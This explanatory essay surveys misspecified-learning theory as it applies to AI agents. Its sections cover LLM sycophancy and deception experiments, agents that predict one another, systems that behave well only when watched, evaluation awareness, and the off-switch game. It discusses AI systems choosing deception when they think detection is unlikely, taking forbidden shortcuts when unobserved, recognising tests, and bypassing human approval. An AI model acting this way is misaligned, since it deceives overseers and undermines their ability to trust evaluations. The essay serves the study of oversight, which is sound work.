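The agent still predicts only 27% approval for corrections, although it has observed 90%. It revises this prediction only if corrections make up more than about 43% of its answers.

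Now suppose users approve of 40% of corrections and 30% of agreeable answers. An agent that always corrects them infers that agreeing would win 60% approval, so it starts to agree. It then sees 30% approval, infers that corrections would win 70%, and switches back. Neither answer is an equilibrium, but both are rationalizable. An agent that counted approvals separately for each answer would learn to correct users in both examples. In Xu and colleagues' model, honesty is the only rationalizable answer when users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreeable answers.

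### An agent that underestimates detection

Xu and colleagues' model of deception has an agent choose between an honest action that pays 10 and a deceptive one that pays 100 if it goes undetected and −100 if it doesn't. If the agent puts the risk of detection at $\theta$, it expects deception to pay

$$100(1-\theta)-100\,\theta=100-200\,\theta,$$

which is less than 10 once $\theta$ exceeds 0.45. Suppose the true risk is 0.6. Deception then pays −20 on average, and an agent that knew this would be honest. What the agent actually does depends on which risks it can conceive of.

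An overconfident agent considers only detection risks up to 0.1. It deceives, and the risk that best fits its results is the highest it considers, 0.1. It expects to earn 80 per attempt but actually loses 20 on average. After 50 attempts it has been caught about 30 times, although its most pessimistic hypothesis predicts 5. These results are roughly $2\times10^{16}$ times as likely under a risk of 0.6 as under 0.1, but the agent's hypotheses don't include 0.6, so deception remains its only rationalizable action.

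A conflicted agent considers detection risks from 0.1 to 0.6. If it deceives often enough, it learns that the risk is 0.6 and becomes honest. An agent that is honest from the start learns nothing about detection, so it could hold any belief in that range. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, supported by a belief that the risk is high. Deception remains rationalizable because an honest agent could also come to believe that the risk is low. Xu and colleagues call this "brittle alignment", but the label suggests more danger than the model implies for an agent with a lasting memory. Such an agent could not keep deceiving forever, because its own attempts would teach it the true risk, and it could return to deception only if it forgot what it had learned.

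A pessimistic agent considers only hypotheses in which the risk is 0.9 or more. It expects to lose at least 80 by deceiving, so it is always honest, and would be even if the true risk were zero. All its hypotheses are false, but because it never deceives, it never sees evidence against them.

Xu and colleagues conclude that what an agent can conceive of determines whether it deceives, not the true risk of detection or the size of the penalty. In their model, this holds for the risk of detection when agents are overconfident or pessimistic, but not for the penalty, which affects the 0.45 threshold. At a perceived risk of 0.1 and a penalty of $P$, the average payoff from deception is $90-0.1P$, so a penalty above 800 makes honesty the better choice. An overconfident agent that had been caught often enough to settle on 0.1 would then stop deceiving.

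### What happened with language models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They describe these as six model families, though two come from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from OpenAI. The researchers did not train the models during the experiments. The models learned only from a record of their last ten choices and results, included in each prompt.

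In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. The researchers varied how often the user approved of each response across a ten-by-ten grid, and ran 50 rounds at each point, with ten repetitions. The prompt told the models to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at what had earned rewards. As predicted, models settled on corrections where these usually won approval and agreement usually didn't. Where both responses usually won approval, different repetitions settled on different responses. Models switched between the two most often where both usually failed.

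A player with no mistaken hypothesis about users would produce a similar pattern if it simply repeated an answer after approval and changed it after disapproval. If both answers succeed 90% of the time, this player will switch in only 10% of rounds, so different repetitions can end on long runs of different answers. If both succeed only 20% of the time, it will switch in 80% of rounds. Xu and colleagues' benchmark is an agent that already knows both approval rates, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learner is misspecified or has sound hypotheses and only ten recent results to go on.

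The deception experiment used the payoffs above, with the choices labelled "exploit" and "report". The researchers tested 11 detection levels from 0 to 1, again with 50 rounds and ten repetitions, and measured how often the models chose to exploit in the last 20 rounds. They set the models' beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task:

| Agent | What the prompt said about the risk | Share of "exploit" choices |
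|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Below 10%; rarely update, even after failures | Near 100%, even when detection was certain |
| Conflicted | Use the observed frequency, limited to between 10% and 60% | Intermediate; fell as the risk rose, but often stayed above zero beyond 0.45 |
| Pessimistic | Above 90%; safety is the highest priority | Near zero, even when there was no risk |

These results match the theory, but the prompts explain much of the match. In the theory, the overconfident agent revises its belief, but only as far as its hypotheses allow. The overconfident model was instructed not to revise its belief, so it was following instructions when it kept exploiting even though detection was certain. Without that instruction, it could presumably have represented a high risk. The pessimistic prompt likewise changed the model's assigned priorities as well as its estimate of the risk.

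The conflicted models are a better test because their prompt told them to learn from results, but their intermediate rates may come from the ten-round memory. After a model had reported ten times in a row, its memory no longer contained any record of having been caught, so it had no observed frequency to use. Including the full history in the prompt would show whether deception persists without forgetting.

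The experiment also had only one agent and a fixed detection rate. An overseer who noticed repeated deception would look more closely, which would change the rate. Two of the six models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, are small, and all six date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models might respond differently to the same prompts.

Xu and colleagues propose designing agents that cannot form the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception. They suggest training on more examples of failure and caution, or removing the parts of a network that represent a low risk of detection. The experiments used neither method. They show that instructions can keep a model's behaviour fixed despite contrary feedback, but provide little evidence that training leaves models unable to consider particular hypotheses.

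### Which wrong models survive

Whether a learner whose predictions keep failing looks for a better model depends partly on what it pays attention to. Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein study people who neglect information that their own model treats as irrelevant. Under his model, the instructor needs only the average change after praise and after criticism, so he has no reason to keep the individual scores, which would show him that the model is wrong.

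Cuimin Ba considers a learner who does compare its model with a rival, but switches only if the rival fits sufficiently better. If the overconfident deceiver required odds of 100 to 1, it would switch after about six attempts, because each attempt multiplies the odds in favour of a 60% detection risk by about 2.1 on average. The pessimist would never switch, because it produces no data on detection. In Ba's account, a wrong model can persist even against the correct one if the wrong model predicts well what the learner sees while acting on it. The mistakes that survive such comparisons are therefore much closer to being self-confirming than the monopolist's mistake is.

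A player might also suspect that its model is wrong without having an alternative model in mind. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) observes that players in a Berk–Nash equilibrium may allow for this possibility but don't become more cautious because of it. It proposes an equilibrium for players who do become more cautious. These players evaluate each action under probabilities that depart from their hypotheses, with a penalty that grows with the distance from those hypotheses.

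Suppose the overconfident agent does this, with a penalty of 50 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its 10% estimate. The least favourable case is then a detection risk of about 86%, where deception pays −71.7. Adding the penalty of 79.2 gives a value of 7.5. Honesty is certain to pay 10, so the agent stops deceiving, although it has no specific hypothesis in which the risk is above 10%. If the penalty were 100 times the divergence, deception would be worth about 51 and the agent would keep deceiving.

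Models can also become more common because they lead to actions with higher payoffs. Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani studied this process in 2023 for people who learn from data that earlier generations produced. A model that fits the data better may still become less common if it leads to worse actions. Suppose a seller in the monopolist's market is certain that sales are $39-3.5x$. She expects 32 sales at a price of 2 and 4 at a price of 10, so she charges 2. She actually sells 34 units and earns 68. A newcomer with the monopolist's hypotheses studies her records and finds that $a=40$ and $b=3$ fit them perfectly. He therefore expects 10 sales at a price of 10, charges that price, and earns 20.

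*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) extends the evolutionary question to strategic settings, where a player's payoff depends on how others behave. In these settings, a wrong model can benefit a player by changing what others do. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and each can demand 7 or accept 3. If both accept, they get 5 each. If both demand 7, there is no deal and each gets a fallback of 1. An agent that cannot conceive of a fallback worth less than 5 will always demand 7. A partner who knows this will accept 3, which is better than 1. The mistaken agent then earns 7 and never learns what its fallback is worth. If most agents made this mistake, they would usually meet one another and get 1, while an agent with correct beliefs would get 3 when it met one of them.

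### Being wrong about the other player's mistakes

With several players, a learner can also misjudge what the others believe. Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto studied two kinds of misspecification in papers from 2021 and 2023. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) compares those papers with its own model. Under first-order misspecification, players may disagree about the facts, but everyone knows what everyone else believes. Under double misspecification, a player is wrong about the facts and wrongly assumes that the other player shares its view.

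Suppose two agents work on a joint project whose true output is twice their total effort. Each agent's payoff is the whole output minus half the square of its own effort, so its best effort equals what it believes a unit of effort produces. The second agent knows that a unit produces 2, so it exerts an effort of 2. The first agent is wrongly certain that its talent alone adds 2.5 to the output. It sees the output but not the second agent's effort, and tries to infer how productive effort is.

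| | First agent knows what the second believes | First agent assumes the second agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity the first agent infers, and its own effort | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| Effort it attributes to the second agent | 2 | 1.5 |
| Output it expects | 6.45 | 7 |
| Actual output | 6.45 | 7 |

In both cases, the first agent expects more output than the project delivers, and it lowers its estimate of productivity until expected output matches actual output. If it knows how hard the second agent works, it has to attribute the whole shortfall to low productivity. If it assumes that the second agent agrees with it, it wrongly attributes part of the shortfall to low effort, so its estimate of productivity stays closer to the truth.

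*Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* reports a related effect in a model where society judges an agent's ability while learning how productive effort is. If society's error about ability is small, its estimate of productivity can be closer to the truth when it faces strategic uncertainty than when it knows what the agent believes. In the project example, telling the first agent what the second one really believes would correct one of the first agent's two mistakes, but it would also lower that agent's estimate of productivity from 1.5 to 1.22 and the project's output from 7 to 6.45.

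## Whether agents that model each other can have the truth among their hypotheses

A misspecified learner would do better if its hypotheses included the truth. This is hard to arrange when two learners are predicting each other, because each one's behaviour depends on what it expects of the other. Giving one agent a new hypothesis may change how it behaves, and the other agent's hypotheses may then no longer include that behaviour.

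A few small sets of hypotheses avoid the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent considers only "grim" strategies, which cooperate until some chosen round or until the other agent defects, and then defect forever. An agent with these hypotheses expects to gain nothing by cooperating after a defection. Until then, its best plan is to cooperate for as long as it thinks the other will. That plan is a grim strategy, so each agent's hypotheses include the strategy the other actually uses.

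If we add tit-for-tat to the set, an agent's best response can fall outside it. After a defection, it may now be best to cooperate once to see whether the other agent forgives, and no grim strategy does that. We could add this probing strategy too, but a partner who considers it may have yet another best response. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this loop, in which every addition can create new behaviour outside the set. Avoiding the loop requires a set that already contains the best responses of agents who consider everything in it. An agent can't consider every possible strategy, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

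### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives any positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, see every past move, update by Bayes' rule and best respond to their beliefs. The paper shows that if every prior contains a grain of truth, the players eventually predict the rest of the game accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. This is an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, so in the prisoner's dilemma it can involve cooperation.

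The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, absolute continuity. This condition requires that any event with positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. The two agents who played a wary tit-for-tat, each certain that the other always defects, meet it. Each gives the other's actual strategy zero probability, so their beliefs lack a grain of truth, but both correctly expect endless defection. The theorem therefore covers them, even though their beliefs about each other's strategies stay wrong.

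As an example where the condition matters, suppose a seller's agent makes the same offer every day and the buyer's agent always accepts. The table compares three priors the seller's agent might have. Total misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that agent's daily forecasts from the truth, summed over all days.

| The seller's prior | Forecast of acceptance after 10 acceptances | Total misfit |
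|---|---|---|
| 1% "always accepts", 99% "tosses a fair coin" | 95.6% | Never exceeds 4.6 |
| Certain that the buyer tosses a fair coin | 50% | Grows by 0.69 a day |
| Any fixed acceptance rate from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 91.7% | Grows without limit, but ever more slowly |

Only the first prior satisfies absolute continuity. A prior that gives the truth probability $w$ has an expected total misfit of at most $-\ln w$, which is $\ln 100\approx4.6$ for the first prior. An agent with the second prior learns nothing. Under the third prior, $n$ acceptances in a row have probability $1/(n+1)$, so endless acceptance has probability zero. Its forecasts for the next day still become very accurate, but after 1,000 acceptances it gives only about even odds to another 1,000 in a row. So an agent can become good at short-term prediction without absolute continuity, though it may never predict the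 whole future well.

### Why prediction and optimisation conflict

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't show that rational players would have suitable priors. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that in many repeated games, players who optimise against sufficiently diverse beliefs choose strategies that their opponents were certain they would not use.

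Elena and Filip's game of matching pennies, which she wins when the numbers match, shows why. Suppose both now know the whole game and play forever, and Elena follows some deterministic rule that is optimal given her beliefs. Suppose also that:

- Filip's hypotheses about Elena include her rule.
- The players' hypotheses are symmetric, so Elena's include a Filip who works out what her rule will do next and plays the other number.
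- Elena can learn to predict any Filip among her hypotheses.

Elena loses every round against the Filip who mirrors her rule. But if she learned to predict him, she would match his number and win nearly every round. She can't do both, so the three assumptions are inconsistent. If Elena's hypotheses are diverse and she can learn all of them, Filip's hypotheses must leave out the rule she uses.

Nachbar (2003) generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the result requires a game in which no action is weakly dominant and a player can guarantee itself more by moving second than by moving first. The prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition. The simultaneous supply negotiation doesn't meet the second, since the most a guarded agent can guarantee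 itself is 1 in either order. The result also covers randomised strategies, but only if, for each one, the set contains a deterministic strategy that always picks an action the randomised strategy plays with more than some minimum probability.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. For play to approach a Nash equilibrium, players must be able to learn one another's optimal play, but not every strategy in the set. Norman shows that players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. The conflict is therefore most serious where one player gains by being unpredictable to the other.

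Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion for games like matching pennies. Before play starts, each player's payoffs change by small random amounts that the other doesn't see. Suppose Elena earns an extra 0.003 whenever both choose 1. She is then indifferent between her numbers only if she puts the chance of Filip choosing 1 at exactly $2/4.003$, or about 49.96%. Because the extra amount comes from a continuous distribution, the probability that her belief ever equals that value is zero. So in every round she has a strictly better number and plays it, and so does Filip.

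If both predicted well, each would be nearly certain of the other's next number. One of them would then expect to lose and would switch, so at least one must be predicting badly. Foster and Young show that in such games rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

Their argument depends on players responding to any difference in expected payoff, however small. It would not apply to a player who chose at random between nearly equal options, but that player would no longer be exactly optimising.

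### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues constructed a large set of strategies that contains the best responses of agents who consider every strategy in the set. Their construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs. These programs can toss coins and consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number $p$. The oracle must answer "yes" if the true probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

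Random answers avoid a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

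An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action $a$ is worth $V_a$ and action $b$ is worth $V_b$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1+V_a-V_b)$$

and asks whether this is more than one half. It takes $a$ if the answer is "yes" and $b$ if it is "no". When the actions are equally good, the oracle may decide by chance.

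To work out these values, the agent forecasts the other agent's behavior by querying the oracle about the other's program. That program may in turn query the oracle about the first agent's program. The oracle's answers are all consistent with one another from the start, so the agents don't have to simulate each other, which would never finish. Some programs never finish for other reasons, which leaves part of their output probability unassigned. The oracle assigns the missing part in the same way for every agent that queries it.

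Leike and colleagues prove that the set of all programs with access to the oracle contains every computable strategy, as well as the best responses of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole set. They also show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary computer can produce a series of guesses that settle on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when the guesses have settled.

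### What the oracle lets agents learn

Leike and colleagues show that if agents know the game and one another's strategies, the oracle gives them a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, where every agent would also act optimally in situations that play never reaches. But these agents have nothing to learn about one another.

Agents who don't know the game may do badly even with the truth among their hypotheses. In another of the paper's examples, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is another player. One repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always playing heads. But each has a "dogmatic" prior, under which any departure from its own pattern would almost certainly bring a payoff of zero forever. Neither ever departs from its pattern, so neither learns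 that this belief is wrong. This can't happen in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, because players there know their own payoffs.

Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. An agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. It therefore sometimes tries actions that a Bayesian agent would consider too risky. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1, even if the agents didn't know the game at the start. A best response here means the best an agent can still do from its current position, so even an agent that ruined its prospects while exploring can play close to one. Leike and colleagues add that the agents generally don't learn to predict what would happen in situations they never reach.

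Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, returned to Bayesian agents in known repeated games. The 2016 paper had claimed without proof that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to these agents, and had stated that each agent had to know the others were Bayesian. The 2025 paper proves that the theorem applies and shows that the agents don't need to know this about each other. Their play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, agents who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time, although Bayesian agents have no reason of their own to randomise.

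This doesn't contradict Nachbar's result. In the matching pennies argument, Filip could work out Elena's next number because her rule was deterministic. If her number depends on how the oracle breaks a tie, Filip can ask the oracle the same question but gets an independent toss. Some randomised strategies in the set therefore have no deterministic counterpart of the kind Nachbar's result requires.

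The answer to Foster and Young is less satisfying. Programs can describe only countably many games, which excludes nearly all of the random payoffs in their argument. This restriction is reasonable for software, which stores numbers to finite precision. The oracle can also adjust the agents' forecasts until two actions are worth exactly the same, by choosing the probabilities it assigns to the outputs of programs that never finish. But real agents have nothing that would balance their forecasts so exactly.

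### Agents that predict themselves

In all these results, each agent treats its own choice as independent of the other's choice in the same round. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their "embedded" agents consider hypotheses about the whole world, including themselves, and forecast their own actions as well as those of other agents. If two agents are copies of the same model, each one's choice is evidence about what the other will choose, though it doesn't cause that choice.

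Acting on such evidence is called evidential decision theory. An agent following causal decision theory weighs only what its choice causes, so it defects against its own copy in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues argue for the evidential approach on the grounds that real agents are part of the world they predict and often resemble one another.

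In the main example, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be its copy. Each agent initially assigns a 10% chance to the other being its copy and a 90% chance to the other's strategy being drawn independently from the same prior.

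Both agents start by defecting, and because they are identical, they always make the same move. Let $m$ be the total prior probability of strategies that would have defected in every round so far. The odds that the other agent is a copy are then 1 to $9m$. Once $m$ falls below one ninth, both agents cooperate from then on. But if strategies that always answer defection with defection make up at least one ninth of the prior, the agents defect forever.

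Both of these outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, which are subjective equilibria for agents whose beliefs also cover how their own choices relate to other agents' choices. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games approach such an equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth and never rule out any of their own possible actions.

They also define a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, in which all agents share one account of how their strategies are related. Play approaches such an equilibrium if all the agents start from the same prior.

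An embedded agent can be wrong about what would happen if it took actions it never tries, and sometimes the error helps it. Suppose two unrelated agents each believe that the other will make the same choice it does. Both cooperate, so each sees what it expected. If one defected, the other would still cooperate, but neither ever defects, so neither discovers its mistake.

Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable priors exist by constructing the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle. It can predict worlds that contain agents who use it to make their own predictions. Again, the proof shows that such a predictor exists but does not provide a program anyone could run.

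The table compares what each approach achieves:

| Setting | What play approaches | Can beliefs off the path stay wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Lehrer: Bayesian players, known repeated game | The play of an approximate Nash equilibrium | Yes |
| Leike and colleagues: strategies and game known to all | Subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium from the start | No |
| Leike and colleagues: Thompson sampling, unknown game | Approximate Nash equilibrium | Yes |
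| Wyeth and colleagues: Bayesian agents with a shared oracle, known repeated game | The play of an approximate Nash equilibrium | Yes |
| Meulemans and colleagues: embedded agents, known repeated game | Subjective embedded equilibrium; with identical priors, the play of an embedded equilibrium | Yes |
| Meulemans and colleagues: embedded agents who see only part of what happens | A subjective embedded equilibrium in which private histories may be correlated | Yes, including beliefs about their own payoffs |

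### Finite agents trained separately

These constructions show that agents can predict one another without contradiction, even when they are equally sophisticated. But the agents have unlimited computing power, and in the oracle results they all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle critical but find it hard to justify, suggesting that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Copies of one model may come close to sharing an oracle, but two companies' negotiating agents may come from different developers and have different training data.

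The theorems also give no useful limit on how long learning takes. A common prior, which goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, assigns a weight of about $2^{-K}$ to a strategy that takes $K$ bits to describe. The bound on total misfit is then $K\ln2$, which would allow $K$ rounds of forecasts no better than a coin toss. For an agent whose shortest description takes up a gigabyte, that is 8 billion rounds. Learning could be far quicker, since simple patterns may predict most of what a complicated agent does, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

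A developer also cannot test for absolute continuity by watching an agent's forecasts. Suppose a seller's agent expects a buyer to accept for a million days and then decide by coin toss each day. If the buyer accepts forever, the agent's forecasts are perfect for a million days, yet its prior fails the condition. Sandroni and Werlang (*A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, 1995) point out that in infinite games the condition concerns events nobody can observe in finite time. They consider it innocuous in finite games, because there it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. But an agent that meets it may still have learned very little by the time the game ends.

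The alternative is to examine the prior directly. But a trained language model doesn't come with a list of hypotheses and their probabilities, and developers have no established way to extract one. Even if a developer had such a list for its own agent, it would need to know the other agent's actual strategy to check whether the list included it. Two separately trained agents might still learn to predict each other, but nobody can currently check in advance whether they meet the condition that would guarantee it.

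## What behaviour can tell developers and overseers about an AI system, and the reverse

Developers can't read a language model's hypotheses directly from its parameters, so they mostly infer them from what the model does. The model likewise has to infer what its overseers want, and whether they are watching, from its instructions, their corrections and its surroundings. More data doesn't always help with either task, because two explanations can predict the same observations, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

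### Two reasons to refuse the same offer

Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the pot that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. People in experiments often refuse low offers, even though they would get more money by accepting. They may dislike being treated unfairly, or they may want a reputation for refusing low offers so that they get better ones later.

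Let the pot be 1, and let offers under 0.4 count as unfair. Write $F$ for what the responder loses, by its own reckoning, when it accepts an unfair offer, and $I$ for what it expects to gain in future by refusing one. Accepting an unfair offer $s$ is then worth $s-F$ and refusing it is worth $I$, so the responder accepts if

$$s>F+I.$$

The responder's decisions depend only on the sum of $F$ and $I$. Clifton compares a responder who mainly cares about fairness ($F=0.15$, $I=0.05$) with one who mainly cares about reputation ($F=0.05$, $I=0.15$). Both refuse any offer below 0.2 and accept any offer above it. A proposer who initially thinks the reputation explanation is nine times as likely as the fairness explanation will therefore still think so after watching a million games.

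Now suppose the proposer meets this responder in a one-off game, and both know that nobody will play again or hear about it. Refusing no longer brings any future gain, so $I$ drops out. The fairness-minded responder accepts anything above 0.15, and the reputation-minded one accepts anything above 0.05. The proposer can offer just over 0.15, which either would accept, and keep about 0.85. Or it can offer just over 0.05 and keep about 0.95, but only if the responder cares about reputation. If the proposer gives that explanation probability $p$, the lower offer looks better when

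$$0.95\,p>0.85,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{0.85}{0.95}\approx0.895.$$

At 90%, the lower offer is worth 0.855 on average, slightly more than the sure 0.85, so the proposer makes the lower offer. If the responder in fact cares about fairness, it refuses and both get nothing.

The proposer at least learns from the refusal that it was wrong. A more cautious proposer, which assigns each explanation a 50% probability, offers just over 0.15, always gets a deal, and never finds out which kind of responder it faces. Suppose it will meet many copies of the same responder, none of which has information about the others. Trying the lower offer once lowers its expected payoff in that round by 0.375, but there is a 50% chance that it then gains 0.1 on every later deal. The experiment is worthwhile if the proposer expects at least eight more deals.

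Clifton gives two reasons why the problem is worse when the agent being modelled is also a strategic player. There are more explanations to consider, since each player may be acting on a model of the others' models. A player may also deliberately disguise its type. He suggests giving agents carefully chosen priors and having them average over every model that fits the data. The priors have to come from something other than the data, such as knowledge of how the other agent was built.

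### A system that behaves well when watched

The same arithmetic applies when an overseer wants to know why an AI system follows the rules. Suppose a system takes a forbidden shortcut whenever the gain exceeds the harm it sees in the shortcut plus the penalty it expects. One system puts the harm at 0.15 and the penalty at 0.05, while another puts the harm at 0.05 and the penalty at 0.15. In tests where they expect to be observed, both decline any shortcut worth less than 0.2. If they come to think that nobody will notice, the expected penalty falls to zero. The first system still declines a shortcut worth 0.1, but the second takes it.

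Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply an older distinction from economics to cases like this. A principal may be unable to see what an agent does (hidden action) or what kind of agent it is (hidden type). They recommend better monitoring for hidden actions, and evaluations that separate superficial from robust alignment for hidden types. The two remedies can work against each other. If closer monitoring raises the penalty that both systems expect by the same amount, both will behave better but still identically. Their behaviour then won't help an overseer decide whether to watch less, though it may satisfy one who plans to keep watching.

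To tell the two systems apart, an overseer needs:

- a situation in which they would act differently, such as a shortcut worth 0.1 that the system thinks nobody will notice;
- an observation of what the system does there;
- the rival explanation in mind, so that the overseer recognises the evidence for what it is.

The last of these requirements is easy to overlook. An overseer who has never considered that good behaviour might depend on being watched is in the position of Schipper's principal before she first delegates. The first two requirements conflict, because the system must think it is unobserved while somebody observes it. Overseers can meet both by reading the logs of real work afterwards, or by building tests that look like unwatched work. The system may also underestimate the risk of detection, as Xu and colleagues' overconfident agent does. It can then misbehave even when someone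 is watching, which makes it easier to catch.

Evidence other than behaviour could also distinguish the two systems, since Clifton's definition concerns data from a particular environment. A developer might examine the system's written reasoning or internal computations. But as Rauba and colleagues point out, agents may reveal their reasoning selectively, and researchers find it hard to reconstruct what a large network computes from its parameters.

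### When the system recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Researchers often measure it by how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. A rise on that measure could mean the model notices tests more often, or that it mentions them more often when it does. The measure also misses any recognition the model doesn't write down.

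The more often a system recognises tests, the weaker the evidence its passes provide. Suppose an overseer thinks a system is equally likely to share the overseer's aims or to behave well only when watched. A system that shares the aims always passes. The other kind passes whenever it recognises the test, and half the time when it doesn't. The table shows what the overseer should conclude after 20 passes if the system recognises each test independently of the others.

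| Share of tests the system recognises | Chance that a watched-only system passes one test | Odds that the system shares the aims, after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | About 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Half | 75% | About 315 to 1 |
| 90% | 95% | About 2.8 to 1 |
| All | 100% | 1 to 1 |

Assuming that tests are independent is likely to overstate how much developers can learn from them. If all the tests from one builder share a feature that identifies them as tests, a system that recognises one will probably recognise the rest, and 20 tests may provide little more evidence than one.

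One remedy is to make tests more like real use. In work summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers measured how easily automated audit transcripts can be told apart from real interactions, and examined the effect of giving the auditor resources from real deployments. More realistic tests give fewer clues to a system that behaves well only when watched, but they also make it harder for a model to tell when its actions have real consequences. A model that has met many realistic simulations may mistake a real system for another simulation. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, because a model may do things in a simulation that it would not do if it thought anyone could get hurt.

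### When an agent should ask first

Overseers also learn about an agent from whether it asks permission. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an AI assistant can act, leave the decision to a human, or switch itself off. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows whether the action is good. A rational human stops bad actions and allows good ones, so the assistant has no reason to bypass her.

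Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, change one assumption. Their assistant also knows something that the human doesn't. In their main example, the human wants to delete some files, and the assistant has obtained a program to do it. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the program is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. These are the payoffs, to both of them, if the program runs:

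| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the program doesn't run, both get 0. If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide based only on the version. On version 1.0 the program is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. Their average payoff is $(-1+5)/4=1$.

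They do better if the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones. The human makes the same choices as before, and the average rises to

$$\frac{3-1+0+5}{4}=\frac74.$$

This is the best the human and the assistant can do without talking. So an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants skips her approval half the time, and half of the programs it runs without approval fail. An overseer who saw only the log might reasonably conclude that the assistant was careless or didn't respect her authority. An assistant that asked every time would look better, but it might ask only because it expected somebody to check.

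If the assistant could say which program it had, it could always defer, and their average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial improvements in information or communication don't always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks a human who knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, it runs one kind of program without asking, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send more messages, but not enough to describe everything it has seen, can also make it defer less.

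In the main example, the assistant asks only about modern programs, so the human can infer from the question that the program is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who draws no inference from being asked and decides on her own information alone. With the payoffs in the table, she makes the same choices as a human who does draw the inference. But if a legacy program on version 1.0 were worth 6 instead of 3, a human with version 1.0 who draws no inference would calculate an average value of $(6-5)/2=0.5$ and approve. Since the program is modern, it would crash her computer, and both would get −5. A human who inferred that the program was modern would have refused.

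If the assistant doesn't realise that she draws no inference from its question, each is wrong about the other. The assistant treats the question as a warning, but she treats it as routine. It expects asking about a modern program to bring 2.5 on average, because it thinks she will refuse on version 1.0. But she approves on both versions, so asking brings 0.

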